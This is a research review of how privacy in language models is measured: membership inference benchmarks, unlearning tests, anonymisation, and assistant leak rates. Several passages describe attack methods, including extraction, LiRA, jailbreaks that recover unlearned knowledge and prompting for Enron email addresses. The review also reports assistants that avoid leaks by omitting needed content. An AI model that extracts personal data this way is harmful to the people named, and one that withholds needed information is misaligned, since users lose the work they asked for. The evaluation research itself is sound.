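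Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, compared membership inference with extraction on a small model with 140 million parameters. They took the 1,000 texts that their attack rated most likely to be in the training data. Of these, 713 were in it, compared with about 500 expected from guessing. They then gave the model the first 50 tokens of each text and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50. For the training text that was easiest to extract, this probability was about one in 100,000. At that rate, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of extracting the passage at least once.

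The model revealed information about which texts were in its training data but, for practical purposes, did not reproduce any of these texts. Google's finding that VaultGemma did not copy its training text is therefore weak evidence about whether it reveals which texts it was trained on. Copied text can also wrongly suggest that a model was trained on a particular document, because the model may have seen the same standard form in a different one.

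### Telling old text from new

The test is only fair if members and non-members are drawn from the same source in the same way. Otherwise an attacker can tell them apart from the text alone. Researchers who train a small model can set aside random texts as non-members before training. People testing someone else's language model usually have to find non-members afterwards, and the obvious choice is text written after the model was trained.

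Weijia Shi and colleagues introduced WikiMIA in 2023, and it became a common benchmark for testing whether a text was in a model's training data. Its members, the texts treated as training data, are Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017, and its non-members are pages from after the start of 2023. At a 5 per cent false positive rate, the best published attack found 43.2 per cent of the members. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tried the same task without using the language model. Guessing "member" whenever the latest date mentioned in a text was before 2023 found 52.3 per cent of the members. A simple classifier based on which words each text contains, trained on 80 per cent of the dataset and tested on the rest, found 94.7 per cent.

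Das and colleagues call such methods blind baselines and built them for eight datasets, seven for language models and one for image generators.

| Dataset and measure | Best published attack on a model | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA, true positives at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Gutenberg books, true positives at 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| LAION-MI image captions, true positives at 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
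| arXiv papers, all earlier months against one month, true positives at 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv papers, one month against the next, true positives at 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| BookMIA, AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki, AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv, AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |

Some of these wins are tiny. Das and colleagues also had to build their own approximate copies of the Gutenberg set and two of the arXiv sets, and their word classifier learned from labelled examples, which most of the attacks did not have. The benchmarks are still unreliable, because if a blind baseline does clearly better than chance, even without beating an attack, nobody can tell how much of the attack's success came from the model.

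The differences can be hard to remove even when researchers try. Researchers can nearly match the dates by comparing arXiv papers from consecutive months, but papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or a marker used in submissions to a conference with a March deadline.

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence that subtracting the blind baseline's score does not correct for a mismatch between members and non-members, because the mismatch can make an attack look either better or worse than it is. The study tested attacks on OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data, using both closely matched and mismatched members and non-members. On web pages about mathematics, the mismatch raised the AUC of the plain loss attack by 0.29 and lowered Zlib's by 0.31. The largest change for any attack was 0.42.

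Researchers continued to use and build such benchmarks after 2024. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, used WikiMIA because so few benchmarks work for closed models, but acknowledged its dates as a limitation. They also made a harder version, in which both sets contain summaries of the same Wikipedia articles, one set from 2016 and the other from 2024 or later. *FiMMIA* (2025) reports severe mismatches in most of the recent text and image benchmarks it checked, which included Hallinan and colleagues' work. Miyamoto, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *OpenLVLM-MIA*, studied models that read images and found that image features alone separated the two sets in part of an older benchmark with an AUC of 0.949. Existing attacks did about as well as chance on the researchers' own balanced images.

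*FiMMIA* describes LAION-MI as mostly unaffected, although Das and colleagues' blind baseline beat the best attack on it. Both findings may be right, because *FiMMIA* used the AUC, while Das and colleagues looked for the few captions that were easiest to tell apart. Blind baselines, like attacks, therefore need to be checked at low false positive rates.

### Removing duplicates from one side

Testers can avoid the problem with dates by using a model whose developers set aside a random part of the data before training. The Pythia models are a popular choice because their training collection, the Pile, has a public set of held-out texts. But some of these texts overlap heavily with training texts, and it is unclear whether a near-copy of a training document should count as a non-member.

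*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), by Michael Duan and colleagues, introduced the MIMIR benchmark, which removes held-out texts that overlap too much with the training data. Wang and colleagues explain how this creates a new difference between the two sets. Suppose a rare document appears twice in the original collection. If both copies land in the training set and the developers remove duplicates there, one copy remains. If both land in the held-out set and the tester only compares that set with the training data, both remain. A classifier can learn this difference. Wang and colleagues cite work by Matthieu Meeus and colleagues in which a word classifier reached an AUC of 0.86 on some of these splits.

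Choosing a different cut-off for overlap does not solve this. MIMIR removes a text only if at least 80 per cent of its 13-token sequences appear in the training data, which leaves many doubtful non-members. A stricter cut-off gives cleaner non-members but makes them less typical of the original collection. Only the developer can apply the proper fix, which is to remove duplicates from the whole collection and then split it at random before training.

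### Splitting the data at a checkpoint

CheckMIABench does not require held-out data. Developers normally shuffle the training texts and save copies of the model, called checkpoints, as training proceeds. Wang and colleagues take one checkpoint and treat the texts used before it as members and those used after it as non-members, since the model has not yet seen them. The order is random, so the two sets should differ only by chance.

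The Pythia test used the checkpoint at step 97,000, more than 95 per cent of the way through the first pass over the data. Members were texts from the steps before that checkpoint, and non-members were texts from about 1,500 steps after it. Four kinds of blind baseline were trained on thousands of labelled texts and tested on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. They did no better than chance, with AUCs from 0.490 to 0.505 and a standard error of about 0.013.

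They then ran six published attacks against five Pythia models with between 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters. The 30 AUCs ranged from 0.487 to 0.513, and none was significantly above 0.5. On the larger OLMo 7B, the best of five attacks reached an AUC of 0.521, also within the range of chance. One attack, MoPe, found 2.5 per cent of members at a 1 per cent false positive rate on the smallest Pythia model. That result would rarely occur by chance in a single test, but it is less surprising among 30, and the advantage mostly disappeared on larger models.

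These results show that similar attacks do not reach the high WikiMIA scores on a fair test, but the models may still leak some training data. With a standard error of 0.013, the test could easily miss a true AUC of 0.52. It is also too small to measure the rare, confident identifications that matter most, because a false positive rate of 1 per cent allows only ten mistakes among 1,000 non-members, and a rate of 0.1 per cent allows only one.

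Shi and colleagues found more leakage in newer and larger models. They ran 18 attacks on OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using a strict overlap cut-off of 20 per cent. Their benchmark, OLMo-Detect, filters only the non-members, as MIMIR does, so Wang and colleagues' objection applies to it in principle. But Shi and colleagues then chose members with matching vocabulary, and matched dates and quality where they could. A blind word classifier scored within 0.02 of chance (0.5) for every type of text.

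Zlib, one of the oldest and simplest attacks, had the best average AUC among the attacks that need no labelled examples, at 0.68. Results varied widely by type of text. Across the eight better attacks, the AUC was 0.50 for academic papers, 0.62 for general web pages and 0.88 for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With the 32-billion-parameter model, Zlib reached 0.99 on GSM8K. A leftover difference in wording is unlikely to explain this score, because Zlib scored only 0.89 on the same problems with a 7-billion-parameter model.

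Repetition in the training data does not explain the pattern either. The web pages appeared nine times on average and GSM8K problems six times. Another set of worked mathematics answers appeared 1.5 times on average but had an AUC of 0.74. None of the nine types of text consists of patient notes, so a hospital cannot tell from this whether results for patient notes would be closer to those for academic papers or school mathematics.

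### Attacks with reference models

The attacks in CheckMIABench need little compute because they use only the target model or slightly altered copies of it. Hayes and colleagues wanted to know whether such attacks fail because they are weak or because language models reveal little about which texts they were trained on. They tested this with the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), one of the strongest known, in a study later published as *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*.

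LiRA tests whether a model predicts a text better than models that never saw it, not just whether it predicts the text well. The attacker trains many reference models with the same design as the target, each on a random half of a large pool of texts, so about half of them have seen any given text. The attacker then checks whether the target's loss on that text is closer to the losses of the reference models that saw it or of those that did not. Both groups have a low loss on a consent form, so its predictable wording is no longer mistaken for evidence of membership. Splitting the pool at random also prevents the mismatch that spoiled WikiMIA.

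Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and used 128 reference models for each attack. For models trained once through a typical amount of data for their size, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. It did not rise steadily with size, and was only 0.553 for the largest model. Training repeatedly on the same data made the attack more effective. The AUC was 0.620 for a 44-million-parameter model trained once on a full dataset, and 0.744 for the same design trained twice on half the data. It reached 0.797 for a 140-million-parameter model after ten passes over its data.

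These averages are a poor guide to the result for any one text. When Hayes and colleagues repeated the training with a different random order, many texts switched between "member" and "non-member". Longer texts and texts used late in training were generally easier to detect. An attack whose results change with the random order is of little use to someone who wants to know whether a developer used one particular document, even if the attack beats chance over a million documents.

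### What a failed attack proves

A successful attack on a fair benchmark proves leakage, because the information can only have come from the model, but a failed attack shows only that this attack, with this access, did not work on these texts. In the results from Hayes and colleagues, LiRA scored 0.683 on a 140-million-parameter model after one pass over the data, while none of the attacks that need less compute beat chance on a Pythia model of similar size. The training data differed, so the attacks may not explain the whole gap. Still, it would be rash to treat the Pythia results as evidence that there was no leakage to find.

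A model's resistance to weak attacks is arguably some reassurance if the likely attacker is a curious customer. To use LiRA against a commercial model, an outsider would have to train dozens of comparable models, at enormous cost, and the result might still be wrong about any one person. Weaker attacks need less computing power, so they are closer to what a customer can do. But attacks improve, and anyone who has downloaded a model's parameters can try the new ones later. Hayes and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on what weaker attacks could achieve in their setting. They measured that bound using one strong attack on fairly small models, whereas epsilon gives a proven bound.

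### Misleading tests of privacy defences

Developers who advertise a privacy defence benefit when attacks on it fail, so they have little reason to look for a better attack. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) examines defences that offer no mathematical guarantee, but whose developers claim they resist real attacks and keep the model more accurate than defences with a guarantee. The paper tests five of them on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and makes three criticisms of earlier tests.

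One problem is that the tests averaged over everyone. Aerni and colleagues illustrate this with a "defence" that protects every record except one, and always publishes whether that one was in the training data. On a test set of 50,000 records, an attack with a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent can have a true positive rate of at most 0.102 per cent. The defence looks almost perfect, yet one person has no privacy, and adding more records to the test would make it look even better. So even the true positive rate at a low false positive rate can miss severe harm to an individual. Aerni and colleagues instead plant records, known as canaries, that imitate the most vulnerable data, and measure how often an attacker detects them.

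They also found that the earlier tests used weak attacks, or attacks that ignored the defence. Some defences, for example, distort the model's loss, which defeats attacks based on loss but not other attacks. A fair test assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works and adapts to it.

The third criticism is that none of the five original tests included a differentially private model that classified more than 80 per cent of the photographs correctly, which made the new defences look far more useful than private training. Aerni and colleagues tuned private training to reach at least 88 per cent, as the defences did, by adding much less noise. The resulting epsilon was too large to give a meaningful privacy guarantee.

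Adapted attacks aimed at the canaries showed that the five defences leaked about ten times as much as the standard test had suggested, and the ranking of the defences changed completely. Tuned private training protected the canaries better than any of the five. The models tested were image classifiers, so the tenfold figure may not apply to language models, but the reasoning about averages and weak attacks still does.

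Later work on language models has addressed these criticisms unevenly. Hayes and colleagues used a strong attack and examined individual texts, and Hu's team measured the worst-protected secret as well as the average when comparing models with the same epsilon. The two benchmarks from 2026 check carefully for blind baselines, but they still score attacks over whole sets of texts. Wang and colleagues left out reference-model attacks because of the cost. Neither benchmark compares defences, so neither addresses the third criticism.

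### What closed models withhold

Running an attack often requires less access than measuring its accuracy. The table shows what each test needs and whether someone could use it on a closed model, whose developer keeps the parameters and training data private.

| Test | What the tester needs | On a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, Zlib and Min-K attacks | The probability the model gives each token | Only if the provider reveals it |
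| N-gram coverage | The model's written answers | Yes |
| LiRA | Many reference models of the same design, trained on similar data | In practice, only the developer |
| CheckMIABench's split | The training data, its exact order and a checkpoint | Only the developer |
| OLMo-Detect's filtering | A searchable copy of the training data | Only the developer |
| Canaries | The ability to add records before training | Only the developer |

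Wang and colleagues note that their method requires public data and training records, which even the Llama and Qwen models lack, although anyone can download their parameters.

N-gram coverage, Hallinan and colleagues' method, is the only attack in the table that works on any chatbot. The attacker gives the model the beginning of a document, asks for many continuations, and measures how much of the real ending they reproduce. On WikiMIA, it reached an AUC of up to 0.64 against GPT-3.5 models. It did worse against newer models such as GPT-4o, and Hallinan and colleagues suggest that privacy protection is improving.

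That may be true, but their data cannot confirm it. OpenAI has not published its training data, so the "members" are only texts that it probably used, and their dates differ from those of the non-members. A filter that stops a model from repeating known texts would also lower the score without removing anything from the model. Separating these explanations would require the training records. OpenAI has them, and could run a checkpoint test and publish the error rates without releasing the data.

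## Unlearning, text anonymisation and disclosure by assistants

If a developer has trained a model on someone's records, that person may ask the developer to remove them. Membership inference can give some evidence of whether the removal worked, but researchers who test unlearning mostly use other measures. Tests of anonymised text, and of assistants that handle personal data, use different measures again. Nobody can convert scores between these tests, because success means something different in each.

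### A model that never saw the data

The ideal test of unlearning compares the altered model with one retrained from scratch without the data to be unlearned. Unlearning succeeds if nobody can tell the two apart. *Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) calls this test the gold standard, but says it is usually infeasible for large language models because retraining costs too much and researchers often cannot get the training data.

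Researchers therefore test the altered model by asking it questions instead. A typical benchmark has a forget set of questions about information that should be gone and a retain set about information that should remain. The model should score low on the forget set and high on the retain set. Thaker and colleagues surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found this design in 82 per cent of them. The benchmarks TOFU and WMDP appeared in 31 per cent of the papers.

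TOFU is the collection of invented author profiles that Hu's team used to compare models with the same epsilon. It has 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them and then try to make it forget 1, 5 or 10 per cent. The ideal reference is practical here because it only requires fine-tuning another copy of the model on the remaining authors. WMDP has no such reference. Its forget set consists of multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge that could help someone make a bioweapon or launch a cyberattack. The retain set comes from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and the main measure is accuracy on each set.

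Even with a reference model, it is unclear what counts as a good answer. When someone asks about an author in the forget set, the retrained TOFU model makes something up. A model that declines to answer therefore doesn't match the reference, though many people would prefer a refusal to a made-up answer. Thaker and colleagues leave the question open. A refusal might also reveal that someone had asked for the information to be removed.

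### Ordinary questions that break the benchmarks

Thaker and colleagues made small changes to the test questions, without trying to trick the models. On TOFU, they paired a question about an author the model should have forgotten with one about an author it should remember, in a single prompt. The retrained model got the first wrong and the second right, as it should. A model altered by a form of preference training refused to answer either. ECO, which uses a classifier to detect questions about the forget set, let correct answers to both through in one example, but more often it blocked both. Both methods had kept most of the retained information when the questions were asked separately. Gradient ascent, a simpler method that trains the model to predict the unwanted text badly, scored lower on separate questions, but its score hardly fell when they were paired.

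One test on WMDP took harmless questions from the retain set and replaced one wrong answer with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the material to be forgotten. The right answer was still there, and the original model generally did better than before, presumably because the new option was easy to rule out. But after unlearning with RMU, the main method published with the benchmark, accuracy across MMLU fell by about 28 points, to near guessing. A hospital chatbot that had unlearned dangerous virology this way might fail on any question that mentioned the virus.

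The benchmarks can also reward a method that removes no information from the model. Thaker and colleagues wrote a filter for TOFU that searches each question and answer for the full name of an author in the forget set and replaces the answer with an apology if it finds one. The filter missed one question in the largest forget set, because the question gave only the author's last name, and it never blocked an answer about a retained author. On WMDP, ECO's classifier had learned to recognise the word "college", which appeared in a phrase that the testing software added before many of the retain questions. Without that phrase, the classifier was right 37 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing.

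A filter may be the best choice if the aim is to stop customers from seeing something, and Thaker and colleagues acknowledge that filters can be very effective. But a filter deletes nothing. They suggest calling the aim of hiding content "censorship" or "alignment" and keeping "unlearning" for removing the influence of particular training data. They also want every paper to state its threat model, which most do not.

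All tests of language models are sensitive to wording, but here the unlearning itself caused the weakness, since the original model performed well with the changed options. The consequences are also different for private information. Inconsistent answers to a history question make a model unreliable, whereas a patient's diagnosis is disclosed even if the model reveals it in response to only one wording out of ten.

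### Measures that survive attempts at recovery

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, looked for a robust measure of forgetting. They calculated several measures before and after four attempts to recover the knowledge: jailbreak prompts, decoding the model's internal states, a little further training, and random changes to some words in the test text. They repeated this for two models (both now old), four unlearning methods and three sizes of forget set. They counted a measure as robust if its scores before an attack correlated strongly with its scores afterwards.

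Extraction strength was the most robust measure overall. To calculate it, the tester gives the model a question and a growing part of the original answer until the model completes the rest exactly. If the model needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer, its score is 1 − 5/20 = 0.75. A lower score means more forgetting. ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the original wording appears in the model's answer, was the least robust under further training and jailbreaks.

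A strong correlation shows that the altered models keep their relative positions after an attack, but they may still hold the knowledge. An attack that raised every score by the same amount would leave the correlation perfect. The result is therefore a better reason to use extraction strength to rank methods than to certify that a developer has deleted someone's data.

Unlearning methods are also difficult to rank when one forgets more of the targeted data and another retains more of the rest. Wang, Han and colleagues deal with this by blending the parameters of the altered model with those of the original. They use as much of the altered model as they can while keeping the score on retained data close to its original level, and then compare only the forgetting. Without this step, gradient ascent appeared to forget almost perfectly because it had wrecked nearly all the model's knowledge.

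The results for Llama-2-7B with a 10 per cent forget set look quite different with blending. Extraction strength on the forget set was 0.83 before unlearning, 0.49 with gradient ascent and 0.10 with a version of gradient ascent that also trains on the data to be retained. That version was best with the 1 and 10 per cent forget sets, but another method beat it at 5 per cent. Blending makes the comparison fairer, but the scores describe a blended model, not the one the unlearning method produced.

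### Newer benchmarks and tests of the measures

The main change since 2025 is that researchers have begun to test the measures as well as the methods. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) combined TOFU, WMDP and MUSE, a benchmark about removing news articles and books, in *OpenUnlearning*, a software package with nine unlearning methods and 16 measures. To test the measures, they trained 30 models with the TOFU forget data, in various forms, and 30 without it. Scores on a faithful measure should differ consistently between the two groups. ROUGE separated them with an AUC of only 0.79, partly because an answer can share many words with the original and still get the key fact wrong.

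In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) extended this test to 150 altered models and 20 measures, including their own Unlearning Depth Score. To calculate this score, they copy the altered model's internal states into the original model, one layer at a time, and check whether the original can still predict the key words of the answer. The score is 1 if the copying impairs these predictions as much as copying from a retrained model does, and 0 if it doesn't impair them at all. Models that had never seen half of the forget set scored between 0.46 and 0.50, close to the 0.5 one would hope for.

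The table shows four of the 20 measures. The third column shows how closely a measure's change after training on the forgotten data matches its change for a model that never saw the data. A perfect match is 1. The overall score also includes stability when the model's parameters are stored less precisely.

| Measure | Separates models with and without the knowledge (AUC) | Stability after further training | Overall |
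|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning Depth Score | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Extraction strength | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Truth ratio (probability of right against wrong answers) | 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| ROUGE | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.46 |

The top ranking deserves some caution because Lee and colleagues designed both the winning measure and the stability formula, a modified version of Dorna's. They ran the comparison on only one model design, with one billion parameters. Their measure also requires a retrained model for comparison, so developers can't use it when they most need a substitute for retraining. Extraction strength doesn't require a retrained model, and it has done well in two studies by different teams.

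Measures that work well on text-only models may not work well on other models. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) similarly tested 13 measures on a model that accepts images as well as text. BLEU and ROUGE-L, which both measure overlap in wording, ranked first and second.

Two papers argue that common tests overstate how much models forget. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes cases in which the measures indicated success although the answers only rephrased the sensitive content. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) also tests related facts from which the deleted one could be inferred, and finds that unlearning is often less effective than it seems. For example, if a model has forgotten that a man has diabetes but can still tell a stranger that he injects insulin before meals, the stranger can infer the diagnosis.

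Tests can also understate how much a model has unlearned. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) points out that attack prompts and further training often add information to the model. The tester then cannot tell whether the model had kept the knowledge or learned it from the test. Running the same attack on a retrained model for comparison would help, but this again depends on having one.

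Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) surveyed work up to the middle of 2026 in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* and still found no unified way to evaluate unlearning. They also conclude that no method they reviewed produces a model equivalent to a retrained one. In their view, how much forgetting is enough depends on the threat. For a copyrighted book, it may be enough to stop the model from reproducing a passage, but for personal data the developer should also weaken its traces inside the model.

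### Removed identifiers and recognisable people

Anonymisation succeeds if a reader cannot work out whom a text is about. The easiest test is to have people mark every name, address and identity number in a set of documents, run the anonymisation software, and measure the share it removes. This test ignores the rest of the text. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy in Large Language Models*, warn that someone may still be able to identify a person by combining harmless-looking details from several interactions.

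Suppose a hospital uses software to remove every identifier from a patient's note, but the note still says that she is 54, teaches at a primary school and has type 1 diabetes. If one resident in 80 is that age, one in 125 has that job and one in 200 has that illness, and the three are unrelated, about one person in a city of two million fits the description (80 × 125 × 200 = 2,000,000). A colleague who knows these three facts could still recognise her, even though the software removed 100 per cent of the identifiers.

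A re-identification test would give the cleaned note to an attacker, who could be a person or a language model, and count how often the attacker names the right patient. The result depends on how many candidates there are, how many guesses the attacker gets and what else the attacker can look up. With a list of 20 candidates, naming the right patient 10 per cent of the time is only twice as good as chance, but it would be alarming with a whole city to choose from. A re-identification rate therefore needs a stated threat model, just as an attack success rate does. As with membership inference, a failed attack doesn't show that a better one would fail.

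### How private people and models think a text is

Researchers also use other substitutes, such as how far the cleaned text differs in meaning from the original. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?*, by Meisenbacher, Klymenko and Matthes, argues that such measures may not reflect what people regard as private. In the study, 677 people from 45 countries each rated 20 of 250 texts from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely private), so each text had about 55 ratings. The texts included blog posts, company emails, medical questions and restaurant reviews. Thirteen language models, now old, rated all 250 on the same scale.

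People did not agree much on how private the texts were, with a chance-corrected agreement score of 0.39. Agreement among the models was 0.58, but it varied greatly with size. It was 0.84 among the commercial models and only 0.13 between the two smallest open models. Models also tended to rate texts as more private than people did, choosing 3 and 4 more often where people chose 1 and 2.

The larger models agreed closely with the average human rating of each text, but much less with individual people's ratings. Averaging partly explains this, because it cancels out individual differences. Meisenbacher and colleagues conclude that models can estimate how people in general view privacy, but not how particular people do. A hospital could therefore use a model to sort thousands of documents by likely sensitivity, but it would be a poor substitute for asking a patient what she minds other people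 knowing.

The ratings also combine identifiability with sensitivity, because the scale treats both identifiers and sensitive information as making a text more private. One text in the survey, by a woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder who feels that she is a burden on her husband, is very personal but names nobody. Someone could reasonably give it a 5 for its content or a 2 because few readers could tell who wrote it. Neither the people nor the models tried to identify any of the writers, so even perfect agreement between them would not show that anonymisation had worked.

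### Information in the wrong place

An assistant that reads a user's emails and writes messages for them has to use names and personal details, so removing them all would make it useless. Researchers who test such assistants often rely on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. In this theory, privacy means that information flows according to the norms of the setting, which depend on who sends it, who receives it, whom it is about and what they expect. A doctor can properly send a patient's diagnosis to a specialist, but emailing it to the patient's employer would violate her privacy.

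An assistant therefore succeeds when its message includes what the recipient needs and leaves out what they should not have. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tests both requirements. Language models generated scenarios in which an assistant has searched a user's files, emails or calendar and must write a message or take some other action. For each scenario, people compared two responses, marked whether each leaked sensitive information or omitted something relevant, and explained why. The dataset has 1,350 scenarios, 200 of them for testing, with 3,516 sets of answers from 599 people.

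Two people judging whether a response leaked information agreed 78 per cent of the time, and their chance-corrected agreement score was 0.56. For omissions, they agreed 76 per cent of the time, but the corrected score was only 0.12. Omissions were uncommon, which lowers the corrected score. The judges also saw only the two responses and not the emails behind them, so they mostly noticed an omission when the other response included the missing fact.

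The human answers made automated judges more consistent. Without them, four recent judge models had an average agreement score of 0.47 on leaks and 0.25 on omissions. When the judges were given people's comments on the two example responses in the same scenario, the scores rose to 0.71 and 0.44. Because judges can agree and still be wrong, Tamber and colleagues also compared them with their own careful labels for 60 responses. Average agreement with these labels on leaks rose from 0.45 to 0.54 when the judges were given only the human comments on the other response in the scenario. The majority view of the human annotators scored 0.62.

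### Why a leak rate rewards silence

Tamber and colleagues report a leak rate, an omission rate and a clean rate, which is the share of responses that neither leak nor omit. The table gives results for assistants instructed to protect privacy. Nemotron is a small open model that the researchers trained further, using two ways of rewarding good responses.

| Assistant | Leaks | Omits | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
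| GPT-5.5 | 14.5% | 17.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22.8% | 16.5% | 64.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.3% | 32.6% | 47.9% |
| Nemotron, rewarded by a model trained on human preferences | 18.1% | 69.9% | 23.0% |
| Nemotron, rewarded by a judge that reads the human comments | 17.8% | 55.5% | 33.7% |

GPT-5.5 had the lowest leak rate in the study, but it still leaked in about one scenario in seven. Both versions of Nemotron leaked less often than Claude Opus 4.7 and came close to GPT-5.5, but the first version left out something the task needed in 70 per cent of its responses. An assistant that sent only blank messages would have the best possible leak rate, zero, but its clean rate would also be zero.

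The three rates also show how often an assistant leaks when it does the whole task. The first version of Nemotron omitted nothing in 30.1 per cent of its responses. Only 23.0 per cent of its responses were clean, so 7.1 per cent were complete but leaked, which is about 24 per cent of the complete responses. The same calculation gives about 14 per cent for GPT-5.5. The small model's low leak rate is therefore due in large part to saying less, and it was worse than GPT-5.5 at distinguishing what it should share from what it should withhold.

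During training, the researchers deducted points for very short responses, because otherwise a model could avoid leaks by writing almost nothing. Instructions to protect privacy can have a milder version of the same effect. Such instructions cut Claude Opus 4.7's leak rate from 34.1 to 22.8 per cent, but raised its omission rate from 10.8 to 16.5 per cent.

Tamber and colleagues made the test deliberately hard by keeping only scenarios in which a simple assistant had already leaked, so GPT-5.5's figure of 14.5 per cent does not show how often it leaks in ordinary tasks. With 200 scenarios, the 95 per cent margin is about five points either way. That is too wide to separate GPT-5.5 from Nemotron on leaks, but the gap in their clean rates is far too large to be chance. GPT-5.5 was also one of the two judges, which may have helped its score. The other judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did fairly badly,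 so being a judge did not guarantee a good result.

The clean rate has its own weakness because it treats a leak and an omission as equally bad. A hospital might accept several incomplete messages to avoid one that reveals a diagnosis, while a user who only wants to arrange a meeting might not. Publishing all three rates lets each of them decide how to weigh leaks against omissions.

### What encryption and federated training promise

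Encrypted computation, which protects data from whoever does the computing, has yet another definition of success. In secure multi-party computation, several organisations calculate a result from data that they do not show one another. Li and colleagues' definition requires that each party receive the correct output and that no party learn anything "beyond their prescribed output". Homomorphic encryption lets a company compute on data that it cannot read. When the user decrypts the result, it is the same as if the company had worked on the original data.

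Both definitions require the protected computation to give the same output as the unprotected one. If a model would answer a question with a patient's address, a correct encrypted version has to give that address too.

Federated training gives a weaker guarantee, because the model updates that each organisation sends can reveal its records. Li and colleagues cite attacks that work even when the attacker follows the agreed procedure and only studies what it receives. A fair test of a federated system would therefore measure what the server or another participant can recover from the updates. It would not show what the finished model discloses to its users.

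## Measuring alignment and privacy in the same model

A hospital needs the model it buys to refuse dangerous requests and to keep personal information private. Researchers mostly test alignment and privacy separately. But the same parameters produce both the refusals and the leaks, so training that improves alignment can change privacy, and vice versa. A privacy score measured before a round of training may be wrong afterwards, even if the training used no private data.

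### More leakage after training on facts

In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) trained three models on 1,052 factual questions, many about obscure people and things, and then checked whether the models revealed more email addresses. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers to each question and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. An answer earned the full reward if it contained the correct fact. Developers often use both reinforcement learning of this kind and preference training on the same model.

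The addresses came from the Enron emails, which have been public for years. The researchers chose 200 employees whose addresses did not follow any of six obvious patterns, such as "firstname.surname". They asked for each address in several wordings and counted how many the model got exactly right within ten attempts.

| Model | Addresses recalled: before | After | Refusals: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
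| Qwen3-8B | 0.5% | 5.0% | 86.3% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 5.0% | 13.5% | 12.9% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 15.5% | 37.0% | 8.8% | 8.8% |

DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest of the three, recalled 31 of the 200 addresses before the training and 74 afterwards. When asked simply to list Enron addresses, it gave 50 real ones before the training and 83 afterwards, and 82 per cent of the addresses it listed were real both times.

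To check whether the models had simply become more likely to make up addresses, Zhang and Mireshghallah also asked about 100 invented employees. The models never produced the invented addresses. This control is weaker than it looks, because the invented addresses contained arbitrary numbers that a model would almost never guess, whereas it might guess a real address built from a nickname. The steady 82 per cent is more reassuring, because it shows that DeepSeek did not start listing more false addresses for each real one.

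There are two other reasons for caution. The researchers describe their questions as free of personal information, but their own example asks for a named person's birthday. Recalling facts about named people is fairly similar to recalling their email addresses, so training on chemistry, for example, might not have the same effect. The researchers also report results from the point in training where recall peaked, which exaggerates the rise. That matters for Qwen3-8B, which went from recalling one address to ten, but it is unlikely to explain the extra 43 that DeepSeek recalled.

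DeepSeek's refusal rate did not change while its recall more than doubled, so a developer who retested only refusals would have missed the increase. (The two Qwen models' refusal rates fell by about five points, and some of their extra leakage may come from answering more often.) A developer therefore has to repeat the privacy test after later training, including training that seems unrelated to privacy.

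### Privacy pairs and private preferences

Other researchers have tried to build privacy into preference training itself. Most of their work uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate model to predict preferences.

Yang, Liu and Li (2026), in *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization*, added privacy examples to the training pairs. In each new pair, the preferred answer kept an invented private identifier secret and the rejected answer revealed it. They kept 500 pairs about helpfulness and 500 about harmlessness, and added 269, 538 or 1,076 privacy pairs. They tested two small Gemma models, with 270 million and 2 billion parameters.

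They measured safety by how often the model gave the higher probability to the answer that people had judged less harmful. As they added privacy pairs, this rate fell from 46.1 to 42.7 per cent on the smaller model. On the larger model, it rose from 44.4 to 48.9 per cent with the most privacy pairs. All these rates are below the 50 per cent expected by chance, and a test of 150 pairs has a margin of error of about eight points, so it is hard to conclude anything about safety from them.

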